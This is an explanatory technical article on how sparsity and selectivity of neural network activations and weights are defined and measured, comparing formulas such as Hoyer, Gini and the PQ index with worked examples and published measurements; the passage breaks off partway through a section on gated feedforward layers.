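# Measuring sparsity and selectivity in trained neural networks: definitions, metrics and pitfalls

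## Neurons, activations and the two properties being measured

Sparsity is the share of a trained network's neurons that output zero, or the share of its connections that have a strength of zero. Selectivity is how much more strongly a single neuron responds to one class of input, such as photographs of dogs, than to the other classes. Papers tend to report each property as one number between 0 and 1. That number depends on what researchers count as zero and which neurons they include, so two careful people can get quite different figures for the same network.

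### What a neuron computes

An artificial neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the products and one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function, the nonlinearity. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, with the activations of one layer serving as the inputs to the next. The last layer gives the network's answer, for example a score for each class. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, writes a whole layer as *a* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the input, *W* the table of weights, *b* the biases and *f* the nonlinearity.

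Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps until the network's answers on a set of examples are mostly right. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations still change with each input. Weight sparsity, the share of weights that are zero or close to it, therefore depends only on the network, while activation sparsity, the share of activations that are zero or close to it, also depends on the dataset.

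Most of the exact zeros come from one nonlinearity, the rectified linear unit or ReLU. It computes max(0, *x*), so positive totals pass through unchanged and negative totals become zero. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 has a total of 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 for the input (3, 1), so its activation is 4. For the input (1, 3), the total is 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so the activation is 0. Neither total in this example is zero before the ReLU, which is why "activations" normally means the values after the nonlinearity.

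Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, recommended ReLU partly because it produces exact zeros. Earlier "sparse" models mostly had activations that were small but not zero. The biological motive was an estimate, based on the brain's energy use, that only 1 to 4% of neurons are active at once. Glorot and colleagues also noted that about half of a ReLU network's hidden activations (those between input and output) are zero right after random initialisation, so 50% sparsity is not evidence that a network has learned anything. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that many recent language models have moved to smoother functions such as SiLU. These almost never output exactly zero, so anyone measuring sparsity has to choose a cutoff.

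Some ReLU neurons, called dead neurons, output zero for every input in the data. They tend to stay dead because training changes a weight according to its effect on the error, and a neuron stuck at zero has no effect. A neuron that outputs zero for a thousand inputs might still respond to a rare one among the next thousand, so using a larger sample can lower the count of dead neurons.

A convolutional network slides the same small set of weights across an image and produces one activation per position. The resulting grid is called a feature map. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses "unit" for both a single neuron and a whole feature map, and averages over the map before measuring its selectivity. Averaging is sensible for selectivity, but it hides zeros. If a map has the four activations 0, 0, 0 and 8, 75% of its activations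 are zero, but the unit counts as nonzero because its average is 2.

### The activation matrix

The activation matrix records a layer's activations for a set of inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Leon computes a dozen or so indicators from it, and apart from weight sparsity, almost everything called sparsity or selectivity is a summary of this matrix. Here is a small invented example with six inputs, drawn from three classes, and five neurons.

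| Input | Class | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 | n5 | Zeros in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 2 | A | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 3 | B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 4 | B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 5 | C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| 6 | C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Zeros in the column | | 4 of 6 (67%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 17 of 30 (57%) |

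Population sparsity is how few neurons respond to one input, and it is measured along a row. Input 1 activates four of the five neurons, while input 5 activates only n2. Lifetime sparsity is how few inputs one neuron responds to, and it is measured down a column. Neuron n3 responds to one input, n2 responds to all of them, and n4 responds to none, so it is dead.

Measuring selectivity also requires the class column. Neuron n1 responds to both inputs of class A and to nothing else, so it is selective for A. Neuron n2 gives the same output for every class, so it has no selectivity. Neuron n5 is harder to classify because it separates C from the other classes but does not distinguish A from B. Swapping the labels of inputs 2 and 3 leaves n1's activations unchanged. Its lifetime sparsity also stays the same, because that depends on how many inputs activate the neuron. But class selectivity depends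 on which inputs activate it, and n1 now responds to one A and one B, so it no longer favours either class.

The activation sparsity of the whole table is 57%, since 17 of its 30 entries are zero. For the same network, this figure depends on which neurons are included and what counts as inactive. Excluding the dead neuron n4 lowers it to 46% (11 of 24 entries). Including n4 but counting every entry below 3 as inactive raises it to 77% (23 of 30).

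A dead neuron contributes nothing to any answer, so it makes sense to drop it when studying how the network represents its inputs, but to keep it when measuring how much computation could be skipped. The cutoff is harder to justify. The six extra entries it counts as inactive all belong to n2, whose constant 2 carries no information about the input. But the next layer still receives that 2, and setting it to zero could change the network's answers. The cutoff also depends on an arbitrary scale. Doubling the activations of n2 and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but the activations become 4, which is above the cutoff, and sparsity drops from 77% back to 57%.

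Dead neurons can matter far more in practice than they do in this table. Leon trained networks on a parity task, in which the label is the product of three of the forty inputs, each +1 or −1. In one configuration, 86.3% of activations were inactive on average and 83.3% of neurons were dead, so the neurons still alive were inactive only about 18% of the time. "86% sparse" is correct, but it describes a small group of neurons that were active most of the time and a large group that were never active. A reader could easily picture a large population of neurons that were each active occasionally.

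In the table, the average share of zeros is 57% both per row and per column. The two averages must be equal because they spread the same 17 zeros over the same 30 entries. A paper that reports only average lifetime sparsity and average population sparsity, both as shares of zeros, therefore reports the same number twice. The distributions do differ, with rows ranging from 20% to 80% zeros and columns from 0% to 100%.

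When two such averages differ, they were probably computed on different data. Leon reports average lifetime sparsity alongside activation sparsity, and says that activation sparsity has the same algebraic form as population sparsity. In the parity configuration just described, the two agree to three decimals. On another task, classifying points from four noisy clusters, one configuration gives 0.836 for lifetime sparsity and 0.822 for activation sparsity. Leon computed lifetime sparsity on training and test inputs together, but activation sparsity on training inputs only. The test set adds only 100 inputs to the 1,000 training inputs for parity, but it doubles the sample for the clusters.

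### Where the terms come from

Neuroscientists were reading such tables by row and by column well before machine learning researchers did. In their tables, each column is a living neuron and each row is usually a picture shown to an animal. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, showed 68 images to macaques and recorded from neurons that respond mainly to faces. For each neuron they calculated a sparseness score that is roughly the proportion of images it responds to. The average was 0.65. When they subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing rate, its rate when no image is shown, before calculating the score, the average fell to 0.33. Researchers therefore had to decide what to count as zero before ReLU networks, and in this case the choice roughly halved the average.

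The row measure and the column measure are distinct, though for some time researchers treated them as interchangeable. *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli* (Lehky, Kiani and colleagues, 2011) credits Willmore and Tolhurst with pointing out the distinction in 2001. Lehky and colleagues compared the two measures using the responses of 674 monkey neurons to 806 photographs. They measured sparseness with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few responses are much larger than the rest, and found more of it along the rows than down the columns. An earlier, smaller study had found no difference. The rows were sparser mainly because some neurons vary over a much wider range than others, so a few values within a row are much larger than the rest. A count of zeros would not detect this, which is one reason to use measures that account for the size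 of activations.

Lehky and colleagues' recordings would also have missed any cell that never fired while the electrode advanced, though they expected such cells to be few. In an artificial network, every neuron can be measured, including dead ones, so figures from a brain and a network may not cover comparable sets of neurons.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Lehky and colleagues call the column measure "selectivity", and *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* likewise describes lifetime sparseness as "also known as selectivity". Neither measure uses class labels. In machine learning, "selectivity" more often refers to classes, as it does for Morcos and colleagues, whose index compares a unit's highest class average with its average over the other classes. The direction of the scale also varies. A higher share of zeros clearly means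 more sparsity, but a high score from Rolls and Tovee means that a neuron responds to many stimuli, so it is *less* sparse. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, which applies both neuroscience measures to artificial units, describes population sparseness as the proportion of units active for a stimulus, but its formula gives 1 when only a single unit is active.

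### Performance on new data

People care about these measurements partly because they hope to use a network's internals to predict how well it will do on inputs it has never seen, perhaps without a separate test set. Morcos and colleagues explicitly raise this possibility for a measure of how heavily a network relies on individual units.

"How well it will do" can mean test accuracy or the generalisation gap. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on the training data and on unseen data. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) measures it as training accuracy minus test accuracy at the end of training. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines it through the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and warns that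 some people call the gap "generalization error", which is easy to mistake for the error rate on the test set.

A correlation between sparsity and "generalisation" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers plotted test error or the generalization gap, the difference between training and test performance. If one network scores 100% in training and 90% on the test, and another scores 62% and 60%, the weaker network has the smaller gap, 2 points against 10, because it fits even the training data poorly. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) therefore treats a small gap as a good sign on the assumption that training accuracy is high. A measure can also predict one quantity under conditions where it may not reliably predict the other. *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023)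 examined training procedures for which one measure predicted the gap, and found that predicting test error from the disagreement between models apparently required different conditions.

Ablation, a common experiment in this literature, means fixing a unit's output, usually at zero, to see what the network loses. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activation did more damage than fixing it at zero, and settled on zero. In the table above, ablating n4 would change nothing because its output is already zero, but ablating n2, the least selective of the live neurons, might change a lot.

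Grokking is a rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has reached its maximum. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named it in *Grokking*, after training a small network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training half within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do so on the held-out half. This makes grokking useful for studying internal signs of generalisation, because training accuracy barely changes for most of the run while test accuracy rises from chance to almost perfect. However, many other properties of a network can change over a million steps, so a sparsity measure that rises in the same period may be unrelated to the improvement.

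Can anyone, then, learn something reliable about a network's performance on new data from its sparsity, or from the selectivity of its neurons?

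## Formulas for the sparsity of a vector, and how they disagree

Each row or column of the activation matrix is a vector, or list of numbers. A network's weights can also be listed as a vector, so the same sparsity formulas apply to all three. Anyone can check how a formula behaves by trying it on short lists, without training a network.

### The common formulas

In this table, *N* is the number of entries and *x* is the absolute value of an entry, except in kurtosis, which uses signed values. L1 is the sum of the absolute values, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares.

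| Measure | Formula | Range | Sparser means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of zeros | (number of zeros) / *N* | 0 to 1 | higher |
| Share below a cutoff | (number of entries below the cutoff) / *N* | 0 to 1 | higher |
| L1 norm | Σ*x* | 0 upwards | lower |
| Hoyer | (√*N* − L1/L2) / (√*N* − 1) | 0 to 1 | higher |
| Gini | 1 − 2 Σ (*x*ₖ/L1) · (*N* − *k* + ½)/*N*, with entries sorted from smallest (*k* = 1) to largest | 0 to 1 − 1/*N* | higher |
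| Treves-Rolls | (mean of *x*)² / (mean of *x*²) | 1/*N* to 1 | lower |
| Kurtosis | mean of ((value − mean)/standard deviation)⁴, minus 3 | −2 upwards | higher |
| Negative entropy | mean of (*x*/*m*) · ln(*x*/*m*), where *m* is the mean of *x* | 0 to ln *N* | higher |

Here are the scores for the five example neurons, treating each column of six activations as a vector. The sixth neuron, n6, is new.

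| Measure | n2 (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2) | n5 (5, 5, 5, 5, 0, 0) | n1 (4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | n3 (6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | n4 (all 0) | n6 (15, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of zeros | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 | 0 |
| Share below 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
| L1 norm | 12 | 20 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| Hoyer | 0 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 1 | undefined | 0.78 |
| Gini | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 | undefined | 0.58 |
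| Treves-Rolls | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 | undefined | 0.29 |
| Kurtosis | undefined | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.2 | undefined | 1.2 |
| Negative entropy | 0 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.79 | undefined | 0.83 |

Mathematicians often report L0, the number of nonzero entries. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) objects that this treats a tiny entry like a large one, so a little noise can ruin the measure. Counting only entries above a cutoff fixes this, but a higher cutoff then makes the same vector score as sparser, as *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* (Zylberberg and DeWeese, 2013) notes for its simulated visual cortex. Top-p sparsity, which a later section covers, sets the cutoff relative to the vector's total.

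The L1 norm is popular as a training penalty because it is easy to minimise, but it measures total activity. By this measure, n2, which is always on, is sparser than n5, which is off a third of the time. *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues, 2015) concludes that the L1 norm should not count as a sparsity function.

Hoyer's *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* bases its measure on the ratio L1/L2, which is 1 when only one entry is nonzero and √*N* when all entries are equal. The measure rescales this ratio so that the sparsest vector scores 1 and the most even one scores 0. For n1, L1 is 8 and L2 is √32, so the ratio is 1.414 and the score is (2.449 − 1.414)/1.449 = 0.71.

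The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. It is based on a curve that plots the running share of the total against the share of entries counted, going from the smallest entry to the largest. If all entries were equal, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The index is twice the area between that diagonal and the actual curve. When all the nonzero entries are equal, as in n1, n3 and n5, the Gini index equals the share of zeros.

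The Treves-Rolls measure is the score that Rolls and Tovee used for their monkey neurons. *Creative destruction*, which applies it to simulated brain activity, gives its range as 1/*N* for a single active unit to 1 for uniform activity. The measure equals (L1/L2)²/*N*. The Hoyer measure uses the same L1/L2 ratio, so the two always rank vectors with the same number of entries identically by sparsity. Reporting both therefore does not give a paper independent confirmation of its result.

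Researchers also rescale the Treves-Rolls measure, which gives n1 a score of 0.33. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* subtracts it from 1, which gives 0.67. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* also subtracts it from 1, then divides the result by 1 − 1/*N* so that the maximum is 1, which gives 0.80. All three scores can appear under the name "lifetime sparseness".

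Kurtosis, the statistic that Lehky and colleagues used, is the same for n1 and n5, although n5 responds to twice as many inputs. The scores match because the two response patterns are mirror images, with n1 high for a third of inputs and n5 low for a third. Hurley and Rickard use a version that does not subtract the mean, Σ*x*⁴/(Σ*x*²)², which is 0.5 for n1 and 0.25 for n5. When *k* entries are equal and the rest are zero, this version equals 1/*k*. Going from 100 active inputs to 50 therefore raises it only from 0.01 to 0.02, and most of its range covers vectors that are already very sparse.

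Entropy measures how evenly a total is divided. The table gives the version from *Research on Sparsity Measures for Rotating Machinery Health Monitoring* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which equals ln *N* minus the Shannon entropy of the entries' shares of the total. Two other entropy-based scores, softmax perplexity and absolute weight entropy, appear later with the studies that track sparsity during training.

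### Two neurons in opposite orders

Which is sparser: neuron n1, which responds equally to two inputs and not at all to the rest, or neuron n6, which responds very strongly to one input and weakly to all the others?

For n6, L1 is 20 and L2 is √230 = 15.17, so L1/L2 is 1.319 and the Hoyer score is (2.449 − 1.319)/1.449 = 0.78. The score for n1 is 0.71, so n6 is sparser by this measure.

For the Gini index, the weights (*N* − *k* + ½)/*N* run from 5.5/6 for the smallest entry down to 0.5/6 for the largest. Each of the five 1s is 1/20 of the total, and their weights add up to 17.5/6, so together they contribute 0.146. The 15 is 15/20 of the total and has weight 0.5/6, so it contributes 0.0625. The contributions add up to 0.208, which gives an index of 1 − 2 × 0.208 = 0.58. This is lower than the 0.67 for n1, so n1 is sparser by the Gini index.

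The measures disagree because squaring lets the 15 dominate L2, while the Gini index gives small entries the largest weights. Kurtosis and Treves-Rolls agree with Hoyer, and negative entropy and the share of zeros agree with Gini. Zylberberg and DeWeese describe the same situation in a population of neurons where a few units are very active and many are slightly active. The Treves-Rolls type of score is then close to maximally sparse, but the share of inactive units is small. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses the Hoyer measure but describes it as "arguably measuring skewness, rather than sparsity". That description seems fair for n6, which has no zeros.

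*Inhibition benefits neural system identification* (Deng, Ding et al., 2026) reports kurtosis, Gini and Hoyer for the same network's weights and activations. This is good practice because a conclusion that holds for all three depends less on the choice of formula.

### Six criteria for a sparsity measure

To choose between sparsity measures, Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen of them against six criteria for how a good measure should behave. Four of the criteria come from Hugh Dalton's 1920 work on income inequality, and two come from a 2004 paper by Rickard and Maurice Fallon. The criteria's names come from thinking of each entry in the vector as a person's wealth.

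- **Robin Hood:** moving some of a larger entry to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers sparsity.
- **Scaling:** multiplying every entry by the same positive constant changes nothing. This property is scale invariance.
- **Rising Tide:** adding the same positive constant to every entry lowers sparsity, unless the entries were all equal.
- **Cloning:** joining a vector to an exact copy of itself changes nothing.
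- **Bill Gates:** once an entry is large enough, making it larger still raises sparsity.
- **Babies:** adding a zero raises sparsity.

The table applies each criterion to a small vector.

| Criterion | Example | Score should | Gini | Hoyer | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | 0, 1, 3, 5 → 0, 2, 3, 4 | fall | 0.47 → 0.36 | 0.48 → 0.33 | 0.25 → 0.25 (fails) |
| Scaling | 0, 1, 3, 5 → 0, 2, 6, 10 | stay | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
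| Rising Tide | 1, 3, 5 → 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 | fall | 0.30 → 0.25 | 0.29 → 0.22 | 0 → 0 (fails) |
| Cloning | 0, 1, 3, 5 → 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 | stay | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.48 → 0.37 (fails) | 0.25 → 0.25 |
| Bill Gates | 0, 1, 3, 5 → 0, 1, 3, 20 | rise | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.48 → 0.81 | 0.25 → 0.25 (fails) |
| Babies | 0, 1, 3, 5 → 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5 | rise | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.48 → 0.64 | 0.25 → 0.50 |

Hurley and Rickard's example of Cloning turns 0, 1, 3, 5 into 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5. This is not a true clone, because the 3 and the 5 appear only once, and even the Gini index changes, from 0.47 to 0.57. The table above therefore uses a true clone.

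Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index met all six criteria. Hoyer met all except Cloning. Kurtosis computed without subtracting the mean met three (Scaling, Rising Tide and Bill Gates), the raw count of zeros met two (Scaling and Babies), and the L1 norm met only Rising Tide. Dividing the count of zeros by *N*, as in the table, makes it meet Cloning as well.

A few of the published results look wrong. Hurley and Rickard list the ratio L2/L1 as failing Rising Tide and Hoyer as passing it. But for vectors with a fixed number of entries, the Hoyer score always rises when L2/L1 does, so both must pass or both must fail. L2/L1 falls from 0.657 to 0.637 in the example above, as it should, and a short proof shows that it always falls in such cases, so both measures pass. Hurley and Rickard also list Shannon entropy as failing all six criteria, but their printed formula gives higher values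 to more even vectors, when a sparsity measure should give them lower values.

The criteria also overlap. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that meets Robin Hood and Scaling also meets Bill Gates, and that adding Cloning guarantees Babies. Pastor and colleagues derive Rising Tide as well, assuming that the measure is continuous and ignores the order of the entries. Under these assumptions, Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning imply the other three criteria, so meeting five of the six is less impressive than it sounds.

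These proofs settle a contradiction in Cao and colleagues' paper. According to its text, negative entropy meets every criterion except Babies, but according to its table, the only exception is Bill Gates. Negative entropy meets the first four criteria in both, so by these proofs it must also meet the other two. The Gini index is therefore not the only measure that can meet all six, although it was the only one of the fifteen Hurley and Rickard tested that did.

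### The PQ index and other later work

Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, proposed the PQ index for measuring the weights of neural networks:

PQ index = 1 − *N*^(1/*q* − 1/*p*) · L*p*/L*q*

Here L*p* is (Σ*x*^*p*)^(1/*p*), which generalises L1 and L2, and the constants satisfy *p* ≤ 1 ≤ *q* with *p* ≠ *q*. The index runs from 0, when all entries are equal, to 1 − *N*^(1/*q* − 1/*p*), when only one is nonzero. The ratio makes the index scale-invariant, and the power of *N* in front makes it satisfy the Cloning criterion. Diao and colleagues prove that it meets all six criteria.

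Pastor and colleagues had derived the same formula, without the constant 1, from their axioms eight years earlier. With *p* = 1 and *q* = 2, the index is 1 minus the square root of the Treves-Rolls measure, so that measure, used in the 1990s monkey experiments, also meets all six criteria once reversed.

Diao and colleagues linked the PQ index to pruning (removing weights from a network) by showing that it gives a lower bound on how many entries one must keep. With *p* = 1 and *q* = 2, and if the removed entries must all be zero, the bound is *N*(1 − PQ index)². This gives 2 for n1, which is exactly right, but only 1.7 for n6, which has six nonzero entries. When they pruned networks, the PQ index and the Gini index changed in similar ways.

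Measures that meet all six criteria can still rank vectors differently, as two settings of the PQ index show. With *p* = 1 and *q* = 2, the index is 0.42 for n1 and 0.46 for n6. With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 1, the setting Diao and colleagues used in most of their figures, it is 0.67 for n1 and 0.34 for n6. A paper that reports a PQ index therefore needs to give *p* and *q*.

Two vectors can also have the same score but differ in how well their largest entries alone approximate the whole vector, which is what matters to someone who wants to discard the rest. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives an example in which both vectors have no zeros and a PQ index of 0.697.

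### Comparing networks of different widths

Cloning matters most when people compare networks of different sizes. Suppose that in every layer a quarter of the neurons are equally active and the rest output zero. The Gini index is 0.75 at any width. The Hoyer score is 0.67 for a layer of 16 neurons, 0.57 for 64 and 0.52 for 1,024. The Hoyer score therefore falls as width increases, even though every layer uses the same share of its neurons.

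Pastor and colleagues give the exact size of the error. Joining *m* copies of a vector of length *n* multiplies its Hoyer score by (√*n* − 1)/(√*n* − 1/√*m*). For a layer of 512 neurons and four copies, this is 0.977, an error of about 2%. The error probably doesn't matter when comparing two wide layers, but it can matter for a narrow layer or a small sample.

Lifetime sparsity has the same problem, with the number of inputs in place of the number of neurons, so the sample affects the score. A neuron that responds equally to a third of its inputs has a Hoyer score of 0.71 with 6 inputs and 0.43 with 6,000. A neuron that responds to only one input scores 1 in both cases, even though it responds to a far smaller fraction of the larger sample.

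A measure that satisfies Cloning and Robin Hood cannot give the sparsest possible vector a score of exactly 1 at every length, though many people would like it to. If (0, 1) scored 1, its clone (0, 0, 1, 1) would also have to score 1. But (0, 0, 0, 1) is sparser than that by Robin Hood, so it would have to score more than 1. This is why the Gini index only goes up to 1 − 1/*N*. It is also why dividing the Treves-Rolls score by 1 − 1/*N* makes it violate Cloning, since cloning n1 then changes the score from 0.80 to 0.73.

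A small change in the Gini formula has a similar effect. The Gini index satisfies Cloning when the formula divides by *N*, as in Hurley and Rickard, but fails it when the formula divides by *N* + 1, as in Pastor and colleagues. Pastor and colleagues label their result a correction of Hurley and Rickard, but both results are right for their own formulas. The version with *N* is better for comparing sparsity across widths.

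### Do the criteria suit neural networks?

The criteria come from economics and signal processing, and some fit neural networks badly.

Scale invariance is useful. Halving every weight in a network halves the L1 norm of the weights, even though their relative sizes stay the same. *DeepHoyer* (2019), which trains networks with a penalty based on the Hoyer measure, cites scale invariance as an advantage.

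However, Scaling only covers multiplying the *whole* vector by one constant. The earlier rescaling of n2, which left the network's function unchanged, is harmless for lifetime sparsity because it multiplies the neuron's whole column, but it changes only one entry in each row. Input 1 in the example has the row (4, 2, 6, 0, 5), with a Gini index of 0.35 and a Hoyer score of 0.28. Multiplying n2's activations by 10 gives (4, 20, 6, 0, 5) and raises the scores to 0.48 and 0.51. The share of zeros, though the crudest measure, is the most reliable here because it stays at 20%.

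Weights have the same problem across layers. When Diao and colleagues computed one index over all the weights in a network, pruning removed almost no weights from the first layer until late in the process, apparently because that layer's weights were on a different scale. Computing the index separately for each neuron gave more stable results.

Signed activations cause another problem, because Hurley and Rickard assume that only the size of an entry matters, so −4 counts the same as 4. The vector (−4, −4, 4, 4, 4, 4) has a Hoyer score of 0, but after a ReLU it becomes (0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4) and scores 0.31. Deng and colleagues measured one layer before and after its ReLU. In the "before" figures, strongly negative totals count as strong responses, even though the ReLU then sets them to zero.

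The Treves-Rolls formula can give a badly misleading score if it is applied to signed values instead of absolute values. *Creative destruction* gives its value for a standard normal distribution as 0.64, which is correct for absolute values. With the signs left in, positive and negative values cancel, so the mean and the score are both 0. That score would rank the distribution as sparser than a vector with a single nonzero entry, even though it has almost no zeros.

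Exact zeros rule out some formulas, such as the smoothness index, which Cao and colleagues also examine. It is the geometric mean divided by the ordinary mean. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so n1, n3 and n5 all score 0. But exact zeros weaken the usual objection to counting zeros, because a ReLU's zeros are not noisy measurements of small numbers. Software can skip them, so for estimating how much computation a network could save, it does not matter that the share of zeros fails Robin Hood, Rising Tide and Bill Gates.

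Rising Tide is debatable too. If a neuron's activation goes up by 1 for every input, adjusting the next layer's biases can cancel the change. Neuron n6 responds to only one input, like n3, but has 1 added to all its activations. The added constant doesn't affect kurtosis, which is 1.2 for both neurons, but the Gini index drops from 0.83 for n3 to 0.58 for n6. Ignoring the constant makes sense when studying what information a neuron carries. Rolls and Tovee did something similar when they subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing rate.

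Babies is the hardest criterion to defend. It requires population sparsity to rise when a dead neuron is added, because every row gains a zero, even though the network still computes the same function. Duplicating every neuron and halving the outgoing weights also leaves that function unchanged, but in this case Cloning requires the sparsity to stay the same.

Dead neurons can greatly increase the Gini index. If a share *d* of the neurons are dead, the Gini index of a row is 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *G*), where *G* is the index for the living neurons alone. In Leon's parity network, 83.3% of the neurons were dead, so the index would be at least 0.833 for every input that activated anything, even if all the living neurons responded equally. It makes sense to report the score for the living neurons and the share of dead ones separately.

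A dead neuron has no lifetime sparsity score, because the formulas divide zero by zero. Diao and colleagues point out that an all-zero vector is sparse if one counts important entries but dense if one measures how evenly its total is spread. Assigning dead neurons a score by convention does not solve the problem, because neurons that are almost dead can have any score. For example, (0.001, 0.001) has a Hoyer score of 0 and (0.001, 0) has a score of 1.

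Programmers often add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this gives dead neurons arbitrary scores. For n4, the Hoyer score becomes 1.69, above its supposed maximum. The Gini index becomes 1 with Hurley and Rickard's formula, but −1.17 with the equivalent formula from Deng and colleagues, 2Σ*k*·*x*ₖ/(*N*·L1) − (*N* + 1)/*N*. In a layer with many dead neurons, an average that includes these scores could depend more on the code than on the network.

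## Activation sparsity measured in trained networks, from ReLU to gated language models

Most studies of trained networks report sparsity as the share of activations that are zero instead of using more elaborate formulas. This works for ReLU networks, but most current language models rarely produce exact zeros, so researchers have had to find another measure for them.

### Exact zeros in ReLU networks

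In image classifiers, the share of activations that are zero is often only slightly above the 50% that random initialisation gives. *Inducing and Exploiting Activation Sparsity for Fast Neural Network Inference* (Kurtz, Kopinsky and colleagues, 2020) reports 53% for ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, and 57% for the deeper ResNet101. Versions with layers twice as wide had 58% and 63%. Layers near the input tended to be below 50% and later layers above it.

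Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can be much sparser. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of blocks. Each block usually has an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, and a feedforward layer, which processes each token separately. Most of the transformer measurements below are of hidden neurons in feedforward layers, so each row of the activation matrix now represents a token.

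Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, studied the language model T5 and the image classifier ViT. ViT normally uses GELU, a smooth function similar to SiLU, so they replaced it with ReLU to count zeros. This lowered its accuracy only from 47.78% to 47.58%. In the base version of T5, which has 24 feedforward layers with 3,072 hidden neurons each, the percentage of nonzero activations fell from about 50% at the start of training to 2.7% at the end, when individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%. The figures were nearly the same on text held out from training. Wider versions of T5 had a lower percentage of nonzero activations but a higher number of them, so whether a wider model is "sparser" depends on whether a paper reports the percentage or the number.

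Li and colleagues also trained ViT on images with random labels, and fewer than 10% of activations in every layer were nonzero. The same was true when they kept the labels but replaced the images with random pixels. A network cannot learn anything from random labels that would help it classify new images, so high activation sparsity is not enough to show that a network generalises.

More recent language models show the same rise in sparsity. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured two models that use squared ReLU, which also gives exact zeros. In a model with 162 million parameters, the share of zeros rose from about 0.5 to 0.82 during training. In Nemotron-H-8B, a pretrained NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters, the share was 0.927, and the listed layers ranged from 0.865 to 0.972. The average barely depended on the text, since even the least sparse of 256 batches had a share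 of 0.918. The two models differ in design as well as size, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of size alone.

Zhu and colleagues describe their counting rules in unusual detail. They counted only exact zeros, gave every layer equal weight, and included only feedforward layers. They also point out that they measured activations after squaring. Squaring can make a tiny number so small that the computer rounds it to zero, so a few of the zeros may not come from the ReLU.

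### Gated layers

The SiLU function, *z*/(1 + e^(−*z*)), gives −0.07 for an input of −4 and −0.27 for −1, whereas ReLU gives 0 for both. Exact zeros in a SiLU model therefore come mostly from rounding. In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), a model had average sparsity of 10.0% before any attempt to make it sparse, because it stored numbers in only 8 bits.

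The feedforward layer itself has changed too. Most recent language models use a gated version, which computes two vectors from the same input and multiplies them:

output = *W*d · (*u* ⊙ *g*), with *u* = *W*u*x* and *g* = *σ*(*W*g*x*)

*W*u, *W*g and *W*d are tables of weights, *σ* is usually SiLU or GELU, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Researchers can measure sparsity in any of four vectors: the **input** *x*, the **up-projection** *u*, the **gate** *g*, and the **intermediate** vector *i* = *u* ⊙ *g*. Here is an invented example with four hidden neurons.

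| Neuron | Gate before SiLU | Gate *g* | Up-projection *u* | Intermediate *i* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.93 | 0.5 | 1.96 |
| 2 | −4 | −0.07 | 10 | −0.72 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

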